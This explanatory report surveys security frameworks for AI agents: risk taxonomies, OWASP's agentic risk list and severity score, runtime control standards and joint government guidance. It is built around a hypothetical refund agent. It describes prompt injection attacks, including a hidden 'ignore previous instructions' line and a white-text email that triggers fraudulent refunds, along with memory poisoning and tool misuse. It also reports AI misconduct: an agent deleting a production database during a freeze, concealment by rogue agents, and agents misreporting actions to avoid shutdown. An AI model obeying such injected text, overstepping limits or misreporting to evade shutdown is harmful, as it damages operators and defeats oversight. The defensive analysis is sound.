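# Security frameworks for AI agents: risk categories, security attributes, minimum requirements and the architectures built on them

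## What a security framework for AI agents has to specify

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human direction at each step. A security framework for agents specifies what can go wrong, which properties the operator must protect, what the system must do at minimum, and which parts of the design enforce these requirements. National cyber security agencies, standards bodies, AI companies and academic groups have all written such frameworks, though some cover only part of this list. Much of their vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security, and some of it is fifty years old.

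### The parts of an agent

In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as hybrid software, part conventional program and part AI model. The model reads a task, breaks it into steps and chooses what to do next. Its instructions come from the developer, who writes a standing "system prompt", and from the user, who makes a request. The model reaches anything outside itself through functions called tools. Retrieval tools read a file or a database, and execution tools change something, for example by sending an email or running a command. Memory holds past actions and knowledge, sometimes across sessions. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. Some agents also hand tasks to other agents and read the results.

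A hypothetical refund agent works in a shop's customer support. It reads 1,000 emails a day from outside the company, has read access to all customer records, and can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. Its instructions contain the shop's refund policy. Its tools are a mail reader, a record lookup and a call to the payment system, and its credentials give it access to the customer database and the payment account.

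Kim and colleagues place agents on seven scales of flexibility: the trustworthiness of outside input, the sensitivity of the data, the workflow, the available actions, memory, tools and the user interface. More flexibility generally means more exposure. Outside input, memory and third-party tools give attackers more entry points. A workflow that the model decides as it runs gives them more chances to redirect the agent. Access to sensitive data and the power to act determine how much harm an attack can do. The refund agent is near the top of the scale for input, because anyone can email it, and for actions, because it moves money. Its fixed set of tools reduces its exposure.

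### Why an agent is harder to secure than ordinary software

An agent takes in data and instructions through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart so that the text can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and predicts the next one. A developer can label a passage as data and train the model to treat it as data, but the label is itself more text. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. Schneier on Security's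 *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces an older problem, buffer overflows, in which an overlong string of data turns into computer commands, to the same mixing of data and instructions.

Nobody can list an agent's choices in advance, because it composes its workflow at run time from whatever it has read. With a conventional refund form, the programmer decides which screen follows which, and a tester can follow each path. Kim and colleagues point out that text from any input to an agent can also end up in any output or tool call, whereas a conventional program has type systems and access controls to regulate the flow of data. Checking each step on its own is not enough, because individually permitted operations can add up to something that nobody authorised, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of 66 studies.

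Baek and colleagues also describe how one bad input spreads. It alters the model's reasoning, which leads the agent to write to memory or call a tool. The tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later reads the changed state back in. If the refund agent keeps notes between cases, an email on Monday could plant a false note about a "standing refund agreement", and the shop could lose money on Thursday without anyone thinking to connect the loss to the email.

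### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

Prompt injection occurs when an agent's model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction from its user. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, which the model does. Filters for known phrases do little, because an attacker can reword the line in endless ways. Better training and clearer marking of outside text can lower the attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal in a test), but David C warns buyers against any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

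A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a timesharing company. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data were lost. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and had no way to express which one it was using, so Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output.

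Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The user must give the compiler a token for the output file, and has none for the billing file. The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler, because its authority comes from the shop but some of its instructions come from strangers. A compiler's code can keep two tokens separate, but a model reads everything as one text and can't be relied on to do the same. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and tells designers to limit the damage and to abandon the use if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

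Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The refund agent has access to every customer's record, although it needs only one to answer a given customer. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would severely restrict the refund agent. A stranger who emails the shop cannot issue refunds, so the agent could not issue them either while reading the email. It could only file a request for another component to decide, and much would then depend on what that component is.

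### From risk to architecture

To change how agents are built, a security framework has to connect five things. A risk category is a named class of things that can go wrong. Frameworks group these by cause, point of failure or harm, and the software security group OWASP lists ten. A security attribute is a property to preserve, such as the secrecy of customer records. A requirement states what the system or its operator must do, in terms an inspector can check. A control is a specific measure that meets a requirement, such as a short-lived credential or an approval step. The security architecture is the arrangement of components and boundaries that makes the controls effective. This order has precedents outside AI. The product evaluation standard Common Criteria (ISO/IEC, 2005) went from security objectives to requirements, then to a specification and an implementation.

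A framework that doesn't specify the risk offers only general good practice. The shop could encrypt every email on its way to the refund agent and stay just as open to prompt injection, because the malicious text arrives through the proper channel. The framework also has to specify which security attribute an attack damages, because one injected sentence can leak a record or move money, and those call for different controls. Baek and colleagues link risks to attributes explicitly. They label each family of threats with the parts of the system it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the properties it violates and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tried it. In their scheme, prompt injection through a tool can affect reasoning and planning and lead to a breach of authorisation.

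Without a specific requirement, two auditors can disagree over whether the shop followed an instruction like "preserve integrity". If a requirement has no control, each developer has to guess how to meet it. A missing architecture is probably the hardest gap to notice, because every item on the checklist is present. For example, the shop may have an approval step that the agent can bypass because it holds a credential for the payment system, or it may keep a log that the agent can edit.

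### The classical attributes and the additions

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Kim and colleagues restate all three for agents. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access information, including the agent's credentials, memory and system prompt as well as customer data. Integrity means that no unauthorised party alters the data or the course of the agent's actions. Availability requires protection against denial of service, including attacks that drive an agent into endless loops of paid model calls.

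Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, add accountability to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and call the result CIAA. They argue that because agents decide and act without a person watching, an organisation has to be able to establish who is responsible for a decision, such as the employee who uses a personal agent at work or the owner of the application that contains it. A system can have the other three attributes and still lack accountability. Suppose the refund agent shares an account with the shop's billing scripts, and an unexplained refund of $120 goes out. The records are secret and unaltered and every system is running, but the shop cannot tell which program made the payment or who authorised it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary had already defined a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability.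 For agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the requirements for attribution: execution logs, a way to link them, and an identity for each agent.

The framework that Arora and Hastings build on CIAA, MAAIS (Multilayer Agentic AI Security), sorts controls into seven layers:

- infrastructure
- data
- model
- agent execution and control
- accountability and trustworthiness
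- user and access management
- monitoring and audit

The execution layer, for instance, contains a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code), policy enforcement, run-time checks and secure connections to tools. To validate the framework, Arora and Hastings match its layers to twelve attack tactics from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and find at least one layer for each tactic. They call this validation preliminary, and it is weak evidence because they did not attack any agent. Matching data theft to the data layer, for example, does not show that the layer would prevent it. MAAIS is also incompletely specified. It lists an "Execution Sandbox" without saying what the sandbox must block, and Arora and Hastings leave clear guidance for each layer to future work.

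Authenticity concerns whether an agent is the one it claims to be. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across company borders, calls for every request to come from a known agent and for every agent to run its approved setup, including the model and the prompt. An impostor with the refund agent's stolen certificate could send the payment provider well-formed refund requests. Inside the shop, the classical three attributes cover these problems, since a stolen certificate is a failure of confidentiality and an altered prompt is a failure of integrity. But the payment provider cannot see inside the shop, so it needs attestation, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines as a verifiable claim, for example about an agent's model version or permissions, that the other side can use without taking the issuer's word for it.

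Controllability, the power to limit or stop an agent while it runs, has no settled name. Baek and colleagues describe a similar attribute, "oversight and accountability", under which supervisors keep the information and authority to detect, constrain or terminate unsafe behaviour. If the shop changes its refund policy and the agent misreads the change, it might pay $150 on every complaint about a late parcel. Even with no attacker, no stolen or altered records and a complete log, the shop would still need a way to halt the agent before the afternoon's emails arrive.

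Beyond this the lists differ. Kim and colleagues add contextual security, which governs what text may enter the model's context and which text takes precedence there. Baek and colleagues divide integrity into separate properties for goals, stored state, authorisation and trust, and add physical safety for agents that act on the physical world. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) combines confidentiality, integrity and availability into one of its six dimensions and makes accountability and provenance another. Some of these differences are only in the labels. Kim and colleagues' definition of integrity, for example, already includes protection against instructions that manipulate an agent into unintended actions, which is most of what Baek and colleagues mean by goal integrity.

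A new attribute should lead to a requirement that the first three would not have produced. Accountability adds the requirement to record which email led to each refund, and controllability adds the requirement to be able to stop all refunds within a minute. Authenticity adds a requirement once the agent deals with a second organisation.

### The 2025 workshop report

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reports on a workshop that the funder Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks convened. It lists work to do, in no order of priority, and was not formally peer reviewed. Its own list of security attributes has eight items, including "trustworthiness", which would be hard to turn into a test.

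The work falls under three pillars. The first is securing agents against outside compromise, including recovery after a successful attack. The second is securing the assets and goals that a user entrusts to an agent against the agent itself. The operator cannot simply deny access, because the agent needs it to do the job, but can monitor and restrict the agent from within the operator's own system. To show why goals need protection, the report gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compare health insurance policies. An agent that overlooks something important has done the task badly, but if somebody set it up to steer users towards one policy, the goal has lost its integrity, even if the user would have chosen that policy anyway. The third pillar is protecting other people's systems from malicious agents, such as when a fraudster's agent writes half of the 1,000 emails a shop receives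 in a day.

Nichols and colleagues expect agents to break several assumptions of current security: that people make the critical decisions, that users and systems behave in familiar patterns, that control is centralized, that the boundary between trusted and untrusted systems is fixed, and that logs are reliable. Existing techniques can fix some of these problems. The program around the model can keep the log where the agent can't access it. A credential can have an expiry date, a maximum number of uses or a maximum charge. Narrow systems often have such limits, but in 2025 Nichols and colleagues knew of no framework that offered them for general-purpose agents.

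Nichols and colleagues' call for a common reference architecture is more ambitious. They model it on OSI, the standard description of computer networks in seven layers, from the physical connection up to the application. OSI gives engineers a shared way to say where in a network an attack takes place. Nichols and colleagues want equally settled answers for agents about where the endpoints are, what counts as software and how agents interact. They acknowledge that this is hard, because an agent's model, memory, tools and planner don't stack as network layers do, and developers keep adding parts. Even an agent's outer boundary is uncertain, because its picture of its surroundings shapes what it does. The report suggests using several nested boundaries as a practical solution. MAAIS, published six months later, has seven layers, but they group security controls and don't describe how data move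 through an agent, so they hardly provide the architecture that Nichols and colleagues want.

### One malicious email

Suppose an attacker opens an account with the shop, buys twelve items at $190 each and receives them all. The attacker then emails a harmless question about delivery and adds, in white text on a white background, that a supervisor has approved refunds for every order on the account. The refund agent reads the hidden text, looks up the account and issues twelve refunds. Each is below $200, so none needs approval, and the shop loses $2,280. Because one email can trigger several refunds, the shop could lose more in a day than $200,000, the maximum at one refund per email (1,000 times $200).

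The risk category is prompt injection. The agent acted as a confused deputy, because the sender had no authority to issue refunds and used the shop's authority through the agent. The security attribute at stake is integrity, because an outsider changed what the agent did. Accountability also fails if the log records the twelve refunds without linking them to the email. Confidentiality was preserved only because the attacker did not try to obtain customer records, all of which the agent can read.

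An inspector could check a requirement such as "the system issues no refund unless the order record shows a return or a failed delivery, and no account receives more than $200 in refunds in 30 days without a person's approval." The control is a short piece of ordinary code that looks up the order and adds up the account's earlier refunds. Engineers call this deterministic enforcement, meaning that the check gives the same result for the same input, whatever the model outputs. The shop can also give the system a credential that opens only the record of the customer who wrote, and link each refund to an email in a log.

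The protection depends on where the code runs. If the developer writes the rule into the agent's instructions, the shop's rule and the attacker's text end up in the same prompt, and the model may follow either. So the code has to stand between the agent and the payment system and hold the payment credential itself, and the log has to be stored where the agent cannot overwrite it. The agent's access to customer records must also stay read-only, or the attacker will use the next email to tell it to mark the orders as returned first. The twelve refunds then fail even if the model treats everything in the email as true. This also inconveniences some honest customers. Somebody whose parcel arrived on time but broken has no failed delivery on record, and now has to send it back or wait for a person to handle the request.

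## OWASP's risk list, severity score and runtime control standard

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Developers and testers have used its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications as a checklist for two decades. OWASP now has a similar list for AI agents, a severity score for their flaws, and a standard interface that lets a separate program stop an agent's action.

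### How OWASP made the list

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work and with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. The expert review board that evaluated it included members from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also lists reviewers from Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon's cloud business and Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. These reviewers know how agents fail because they build or protect them, though some of their employers profit from concern about the subject. The announcement describes the guidance as data-driven but gives no figures for how often each risk occurs, so the list is probably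 best read as expert judgement.

The list condenses *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a catalogue of 15 threats that OWASP published in February 2025. OWASP updated the catalogue to version 1.1 to match the Top 10, and the security company Fidelis Security now counts 17 threats in it. The catalogue lists untraceability, where nobody can establish who did what, as a separate threat, but the Top 10 does not. A shop whose refund agent shares an account with its billing scripts would have to look for that problem under other headings.

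OWASP also has separate lists for language models and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a vendor's guide, the language model list treats the model as something that receives input and produces output, the MCP list covers the connection to tools, and the agentic list covers what happens once the model acts.

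### The ten categories

Each entry has a code from ASI01 to ASI10, named after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. Giskard (2025) notes that each comes with examples, prevention tips and attack scenarios. Some entries name a cause, others the part of the system that fails, and others the resulting damage.

In goal hijack (ASI01), malicious content changes an agent's objectives or the path it takes towards them, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden text in an email make the assistant send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. The first control LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* lists against goal hijack is to treat all natural-language input as untrusted, including documents, calendar entries and messages from other agents.

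Supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) are also a cause, because the harm begins with a compromised tool, prompt or other component that the agent loads. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an exploit of GitHub's MCP connection, in which instructions in a public project's issue list led an agent to publish data from the user's private projects. The main defence is an inventory of approved components with fixed versions and verified origins.

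In the rogue agents category (ASI10), the agent itself is the source of the risk. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company's production database during a change freeze in July 2025. The operator needs a way to shut the agent down from outside. OWASP warns in its scoring document that a software command is inadequate if the agent can ignore it, and mentions network-level or infrastructure-level kill switches.

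Five entries each cover a specific point of failure. Tool misuse (ASI02) occurs at the tool call, when an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. In OWASP's example, an outsider inserted a prompt into a release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. The control is to restrict what each tool can do and check every call before it runs. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) involves credentials, which an agent may reuse, escalate or leak. For example, an agent might keep an administrator's credentials from one session and use them in the next, a case that OWASP scores in the same document. Credentials that expire at the end of a task prevent this.

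Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) affects the information an agent stores or retrieves. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes it as planting false knowledge that can trigger hidden or risky behaviour in later sessions. OWASP's example is an attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. Operators can limit what an agent may write to memory, record where each item came from and delete old items.

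Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) can let a rogue server impersonate a trusted agent and collect the data that other agents send it. Agents can prevent this by authenticating each other and signing their messages. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) occurs when a confident, polished explanation leads someone to approve a harmful action. If the refund agent writes the summary that a supervisor reads before approving a $500 refund, that summary may repeat the attacker's false claims. The approval screen should instead show the order record, taken directly from the database.

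The two remaining entries are consequences. Unexpected code execution (ASI05) occurs when an attacker's text runs as code on the agent's machine, as researchers showed with the early agent AutoGPT. A sandbox limits the damage. Cascading failures (ASI08) spread from one agent to others. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker makes a warehouse agent report a component shortage when its shelves are full. A planning agent acts on the report by ordering other warehouses to send their stock, which creates real shortages elsewhere. The planning agent could check the count against a second source, or hold any unusually large order for a person to review.

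Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these risks are not theoretical, but their post names incidents for only six of the ten categories. Four of the six (EchoLeak, the GitHub exploit, AutoGPT and Gemini) were demonstrations by security researchers, which show that an attack works but not how often criminals use it.

The principle of "least agency" applies across the list. The security company Aikido summarises it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege would limit how many customer records the refund agent can open. Applying least agency also means deciding whether the agent should issue refunds unprompted or only prepare them.

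### Where the malicious email belongs

The email that cost the shop twelve refunds of $190 fits at least three categories. It is a goal hijack, because hidden text changed what the agent set out to do. It is tool misuse, because the agent made valid calls to the payment system for a harmful purpose. It is also identity and privilege abuse, because the agent acted as a confused deputy. If the agent had also saved a note that this customer's refunds were pre-approved, memory poisoning would be a fourth.

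OWASP's own examples have the same problem. The Amazon Q prompt arrived in a tampered software release, so it could equally be classed as a supply chain case. The GitHub exploit is filed under supply chain, but it worked through malicious text that an agent read, which is how a goal hijack works. OWASP acknowledges in the scoring document that agentic risks often overlap or reinforce each other, and says that some repetition between entries is intentional.

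The overlap makes incident counts unreliable, since two companies could file the same attack under different codes. It also affects which controls a company buys. A company that files the email under goal hijack alone may spend its budget on filtering incoming text and remain open to the attack. The controls that would have stopped the refunds, a check on each payment and a narrower credential, belong to ASI02 and ASI03. So it is safer to give an incident every code that fits and look at the controls for each.

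OWASP's risk list doesn't define how much a company must do to address each risk. Its advice to "treat all natural-language input as untrusted" is good, but an inspector can't check whether a company follows it until someone specifies what untrusted text must never be able to cause. LatticeFlow AI assigns four controls to goal hijack and links them to pass-or-fail tests for agents. Other users of the list have to make similar choices themselves.

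### How the severity score works

AIVSS is OWASP's scoring system for flaws in AI agents. Version 0.8 has its own list of ten risks, which only partly matches the Top 10. The AIVSS list includes untraceability and unsafe interaction with critical systems such as a water plant, but has no separate entry for misplaced human trust. An appendix maps one list to the other.

OWASP's severity score, AIVSS, builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. A CVSS score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, which rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to the systems connected to it.

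OWASP argues that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent. A SQL injection flaw in a passive reporting tool might score 8.0. An agent with that flaw could read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor. AIVSS therefore treats the gap between the CVSS score and 10 as room for extra risk, and the agent's capabilities fill part of it:

Agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

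AIVSS score = (CVSS score + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up the scores for ten characteristics of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The first two values are close because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the operator has validated. A final score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

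### A score for the refund agent

In CVSS terms, the attacker behind the malicious email works over the internet, needs only an ordinary customer account and relies on no action by the shop's staff. The attack leaks no data and doesn't interrupt service. The damage to integrity is rated low if the assessor considers only the refunds on one account. OWASP scores this combination of ratings 5.3 in its untraceability example.

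The ten factors for the agent, before the shop adds any controls, might look like this:

| Factor | The refund agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Issues real refunds without approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Can read and write, but has a small fixed set | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Text directly determines which tool runs | 1.0 |
| Context | Uses the email and the customer's record | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Output varies, and the refund rules are only in the prompt | 1.0 |
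| Opacity | Logs refunds without linking them to emails | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps information only while handling a case | 0.5 |
| Identity | Always uses the same account | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works alone | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its own setup | 0.0 |

The sum is 5.0. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection many times, so the threat multiplier is at least 0.97, which is also OWASP's default. With no effective controls, the mitigation factor is 1.00.

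Agentic uplift = (10 − 5.3) × (5.0 ÷ 10) × 0.97 = 2.28

AIVSS score = (5.3 + 2.28) × 1.00 = 7.58, which rounds to 7.6

The flaw's rating has risen from medium to high. If the shop now adds and tests the refund check from the earlier example, and the agent cannot bypass it, the mitigation factor falls to 0.67 and the score to 5.1.

### How much of the score is judgement

Most of the inputs are expert judgement. The threat multiplier is the closest to a fact, because a working exploit either exists or doesn't. The CVSS ratings follow published definitions but leave room for interpretation. An assessor who considers everything the agent can reach, and rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, would start from 8.7 and end at 9.3, which is Critical. The ten factors make less difference here. If a stricter assessor raised the scores for tools, context and opacity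 to 1.0, the result would be 8.3, which is still High.

Experts also chose the numbers in the formula. OWASP describes the 0.67 floor as a provisional value that the project agreed on and will adjust as organisations report data. Because of the floor, the refund agent's flaw still scores 5.1 even though the new check blocks all twelve refunds. That is barely below the 5.3 it scored before anyone considered the agent's capabilities. OWASP justifies the floor by arguing that agents behave in ways that validated controls can't fully cover. That may be right for agents in general, but it means the score cannot show that the shop has blocked this particular attack.

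The ten factors have equal weight, which is hard to defend. If a person had to approve every refund, the autonomy score would fall from 1.0 to 0, but the total would fall only from 7.6 to 7.1. The total would fall further if the assessor also counted the approval step as a mitigation, and the guidance on the factors does little to prevent assessors from counting one control twice like this.

AIVSS also pushes scores together at the top of the scale. Eight of OWASP's worked examples start from CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4, and all end between 8.9 and 10.0. With the factor scores above, even the most trivial flaw in the unprotected refund agent would score 4.9, so no flaw in that agent could be rated Low. A list on which nearly everything is Critical gives a security team little help in deciding what to fix first.

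OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It tells users not to average scores and to treat two scores in the same band as equal, because going from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. The formula still adds and multiplies such numbers. The breakdown of factors is probably more useful than the total. When the uplift is large compared with the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. This is sensible advice for prompt injection, which may have no complete fix.

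The shop still has to decide how to respond to a score of 7.6. It could switch the agent off, lower the $200 limit or accept the losses, depending on how much it saves by automating refunds. The AIVSS team is drafting a companion method that uses decision trees to turn severity bands into decisions about what to fix.

### What the Agent Control Standard defines

The Agent Control Standard specifies how a separate program can inspect and stop an agent's actions while the agent runs. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) reports that version 0.1.0 became public on 27 May 2026. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation. OWASP already hosted a specification called AOS, which has the same three parts as the standard and includes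 a sample of OWASP's code for checking tool calls.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* depends on hooks, which are points where the host (the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) pauses and calls other code. Many coding assistants and agent frameworks already have hooks, but each has its own format, so a company that uses four products has to write its rules four times. ACS defines one format for the messages between the host and a "Guardian Agent", which decides whether an action may go ahead. It presents this portability between frameworks as a main purpose. A Guardian doesn't need a language model and can be a short program with fixed rules, which makes deterministic enforcement possible.

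The first of the three layers, Instrument, contains the hooks. Draft documentation for the Agent Control Standard lists 16 hooks, six of which are mandatory: session start, an incoming message or other trigger, a tool call request, the tool's result, the agent's response and session end. Optional hooks cover events such as writing to memory or starting another agent. The Guardian can return one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.

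For the refund agent, the sequence would be as follows:

1. The model reads the malicious email and outputs a call to the payment tool for a $190 refund.
2. The host holds the call and sends the Guardian the tool's name, the amount, the order number and the session's identifier.
3. The Guardian looks up the order, finds no return or failed delivery, and answers "deny".
4. The host discards the call, and the payment system never receives it.

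For a legitimate refund of $350, the Guardian could return "ask", and the host would wait for a person to decide. The hook on the tool's result runs after the money has been sent, so it can't prevent the refund, but it can still keep a harmful result from reaching the model.

The second layer, Trace, records each step and each verdict in formats that existing security monitoring tools can read. The core of the standard also links the entries in a session's history with a rolling hash, a short code computed from each entry and the one before it, so that later changes to the history can be detected. In the draft, this basic chain covers only a description of each step. Organizations that want proof of what each request contained need the optional audit profile. Another optional profile records where each piece of data came from, which is required by designs such as Google's CaMeL that restrict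 actions according to the data's origin.

Inspect, the third layer, is an inventory of the agent's models, tools, memory stores and connections to other agents. The Guardian receives it at the start of a session and can refuse to continue if the inventory lists a banned component. Agents can acquire tools while they run, and a further profile reports those changes. Without that profile, a host could replace the refund agent's model during a session and the Guardian would still have the old inventory.

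### Whether a "deny" really stops the call

The Guardian decides, but the host must enforce the decision, so the protection depends on how well each host implements the standard. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations*, by the GitHub contributor bar-capsule (2026), proposes code to connect two coding assistants and NVIDIA's agent toolkit to a Guardian. In the test with NVIDIA's toolkit, the function did not run after a "deny". This is direct evidence that the mechanism works, although it comes from the code's developer and the test involved no attacker.

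A reviewer found serious errors in the first version. The code for the two coding assistants let an action proceed when it didn't recognise the Guardian's verdict, even if the verdict was just mistyped. The messages also didn't follow the standard's format. The tests missed this because the sample Guardian contained the same mistake. bar-capsule revised the code and added tests against the official format. Errors like these are common in new software, but developers tend to copy reference code into their own products.

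The default setting is a bigger concern for the refund agent. According to bar-capsule's notes, if the Guardian does not answer, the host lets the action proceed and records that it did so. This keeps a coding assistant usable during an outage, but it also lets an attacker who can overload the Guardian get refunds from the shop. The shop would therefore have to change the setting to block payments whenever no verdict arrives. According to a README for the Agent Control Standard, the sample Guardian application and agent instrumentation are planned for version 1, after the 0.1 preview.

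### Microsoft's specification with the same initials

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate project that also uses the abbreviation ACS. It is the policy layer of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Its central component is a file called a manifest, which sets the rules that apply at each stage of the agent's work (input, model, tool call, tool result and output). Microsoft designed the specification to work with existing policy languages such as Rego, which companies already use to write access rules for other software.

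OWASP's standard covers the messages between a host and a Guardian, whichever companies make them, as well as the records and the inventory, while Microsoft's covers how a company writes its rules and how a software library evaluates them. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, a developer adds a check to an email tool. The check can allow, alter or block a message, and the host submits a complete description of the situation before and after each call. The host must then apply the verdict, according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, so a faulty host is as much of a problem here as with OWASP's standard. A Guardian could in principle use Microsoft's library to reach its decisions, and a company might end up using both standards.

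Neither project supplies the rule itself. A Guardian that allowed every request could still exchange valid messages with the refund agent. The shop has to decide when a refund is due and what counts as proof, and it has to keep the payment credential out of the agent's reach so that the agent cannot bypass the hook.

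## The joint guidance of six national cyber security agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other government agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes the guide as the alliance's first specifically on AI agents.

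The agencies address governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and say which parts of the advice are for developers, vendors or operators. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, counts over 100 recommendations, none of them legally binding. In The National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026), another firm, Polsinelli, still expects guidance like this to shape duties of care, the standard by which courts judge negligence. Crowell & Moring thinks it may also influence the security requirements that the US Department of Defense is preparing for the AI it buys.

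The agencies want organisations to protect agents within their existing security programmes, because agents are IT systems and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. An organisation with working access controls and an incident plan can therefore build on those. But the agencies warn that rules written for human staff don't always work for agents, and that tools and standards for agent security are immature.

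### Five risk categories

Privilege risks come from the access an organisation gives an agent, which determines how much harm the agent can do. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The agencies call this a confused deputy. The logs look legitimate because the procurement agent approved the payments under its own identity, and they don't show who was directing it. A shop that searched its logs for unknown accounts or failed logins would miss the twelve fraudulent refunds of $190 for the same reason.

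Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices made before the agent starts work, such as unvetted components, outdated lists of permitted actions or weak separation between systems. In a scenario similar to that of the refund agent, a customer support agent sorts tickets and looks up accounts, and its owner adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing what that component can access. The system checks permissions at start-up and reuses the result. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every call to a sensitive function would have given the system a chance to refuse the first one.

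The agencies define behaviour risks as the ways in which agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. In their scenario, an agent that installs software patches can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The example is an odd choice, since the agent did what it was told and the fault lies in its permissions. A better fit is the shorter example of an agent that might turn off security updates to avoid restarts because its goal is to maximise a system's uptime. The agencies also include deception, such as an agent misreporting its actions to avoid a shutdown.

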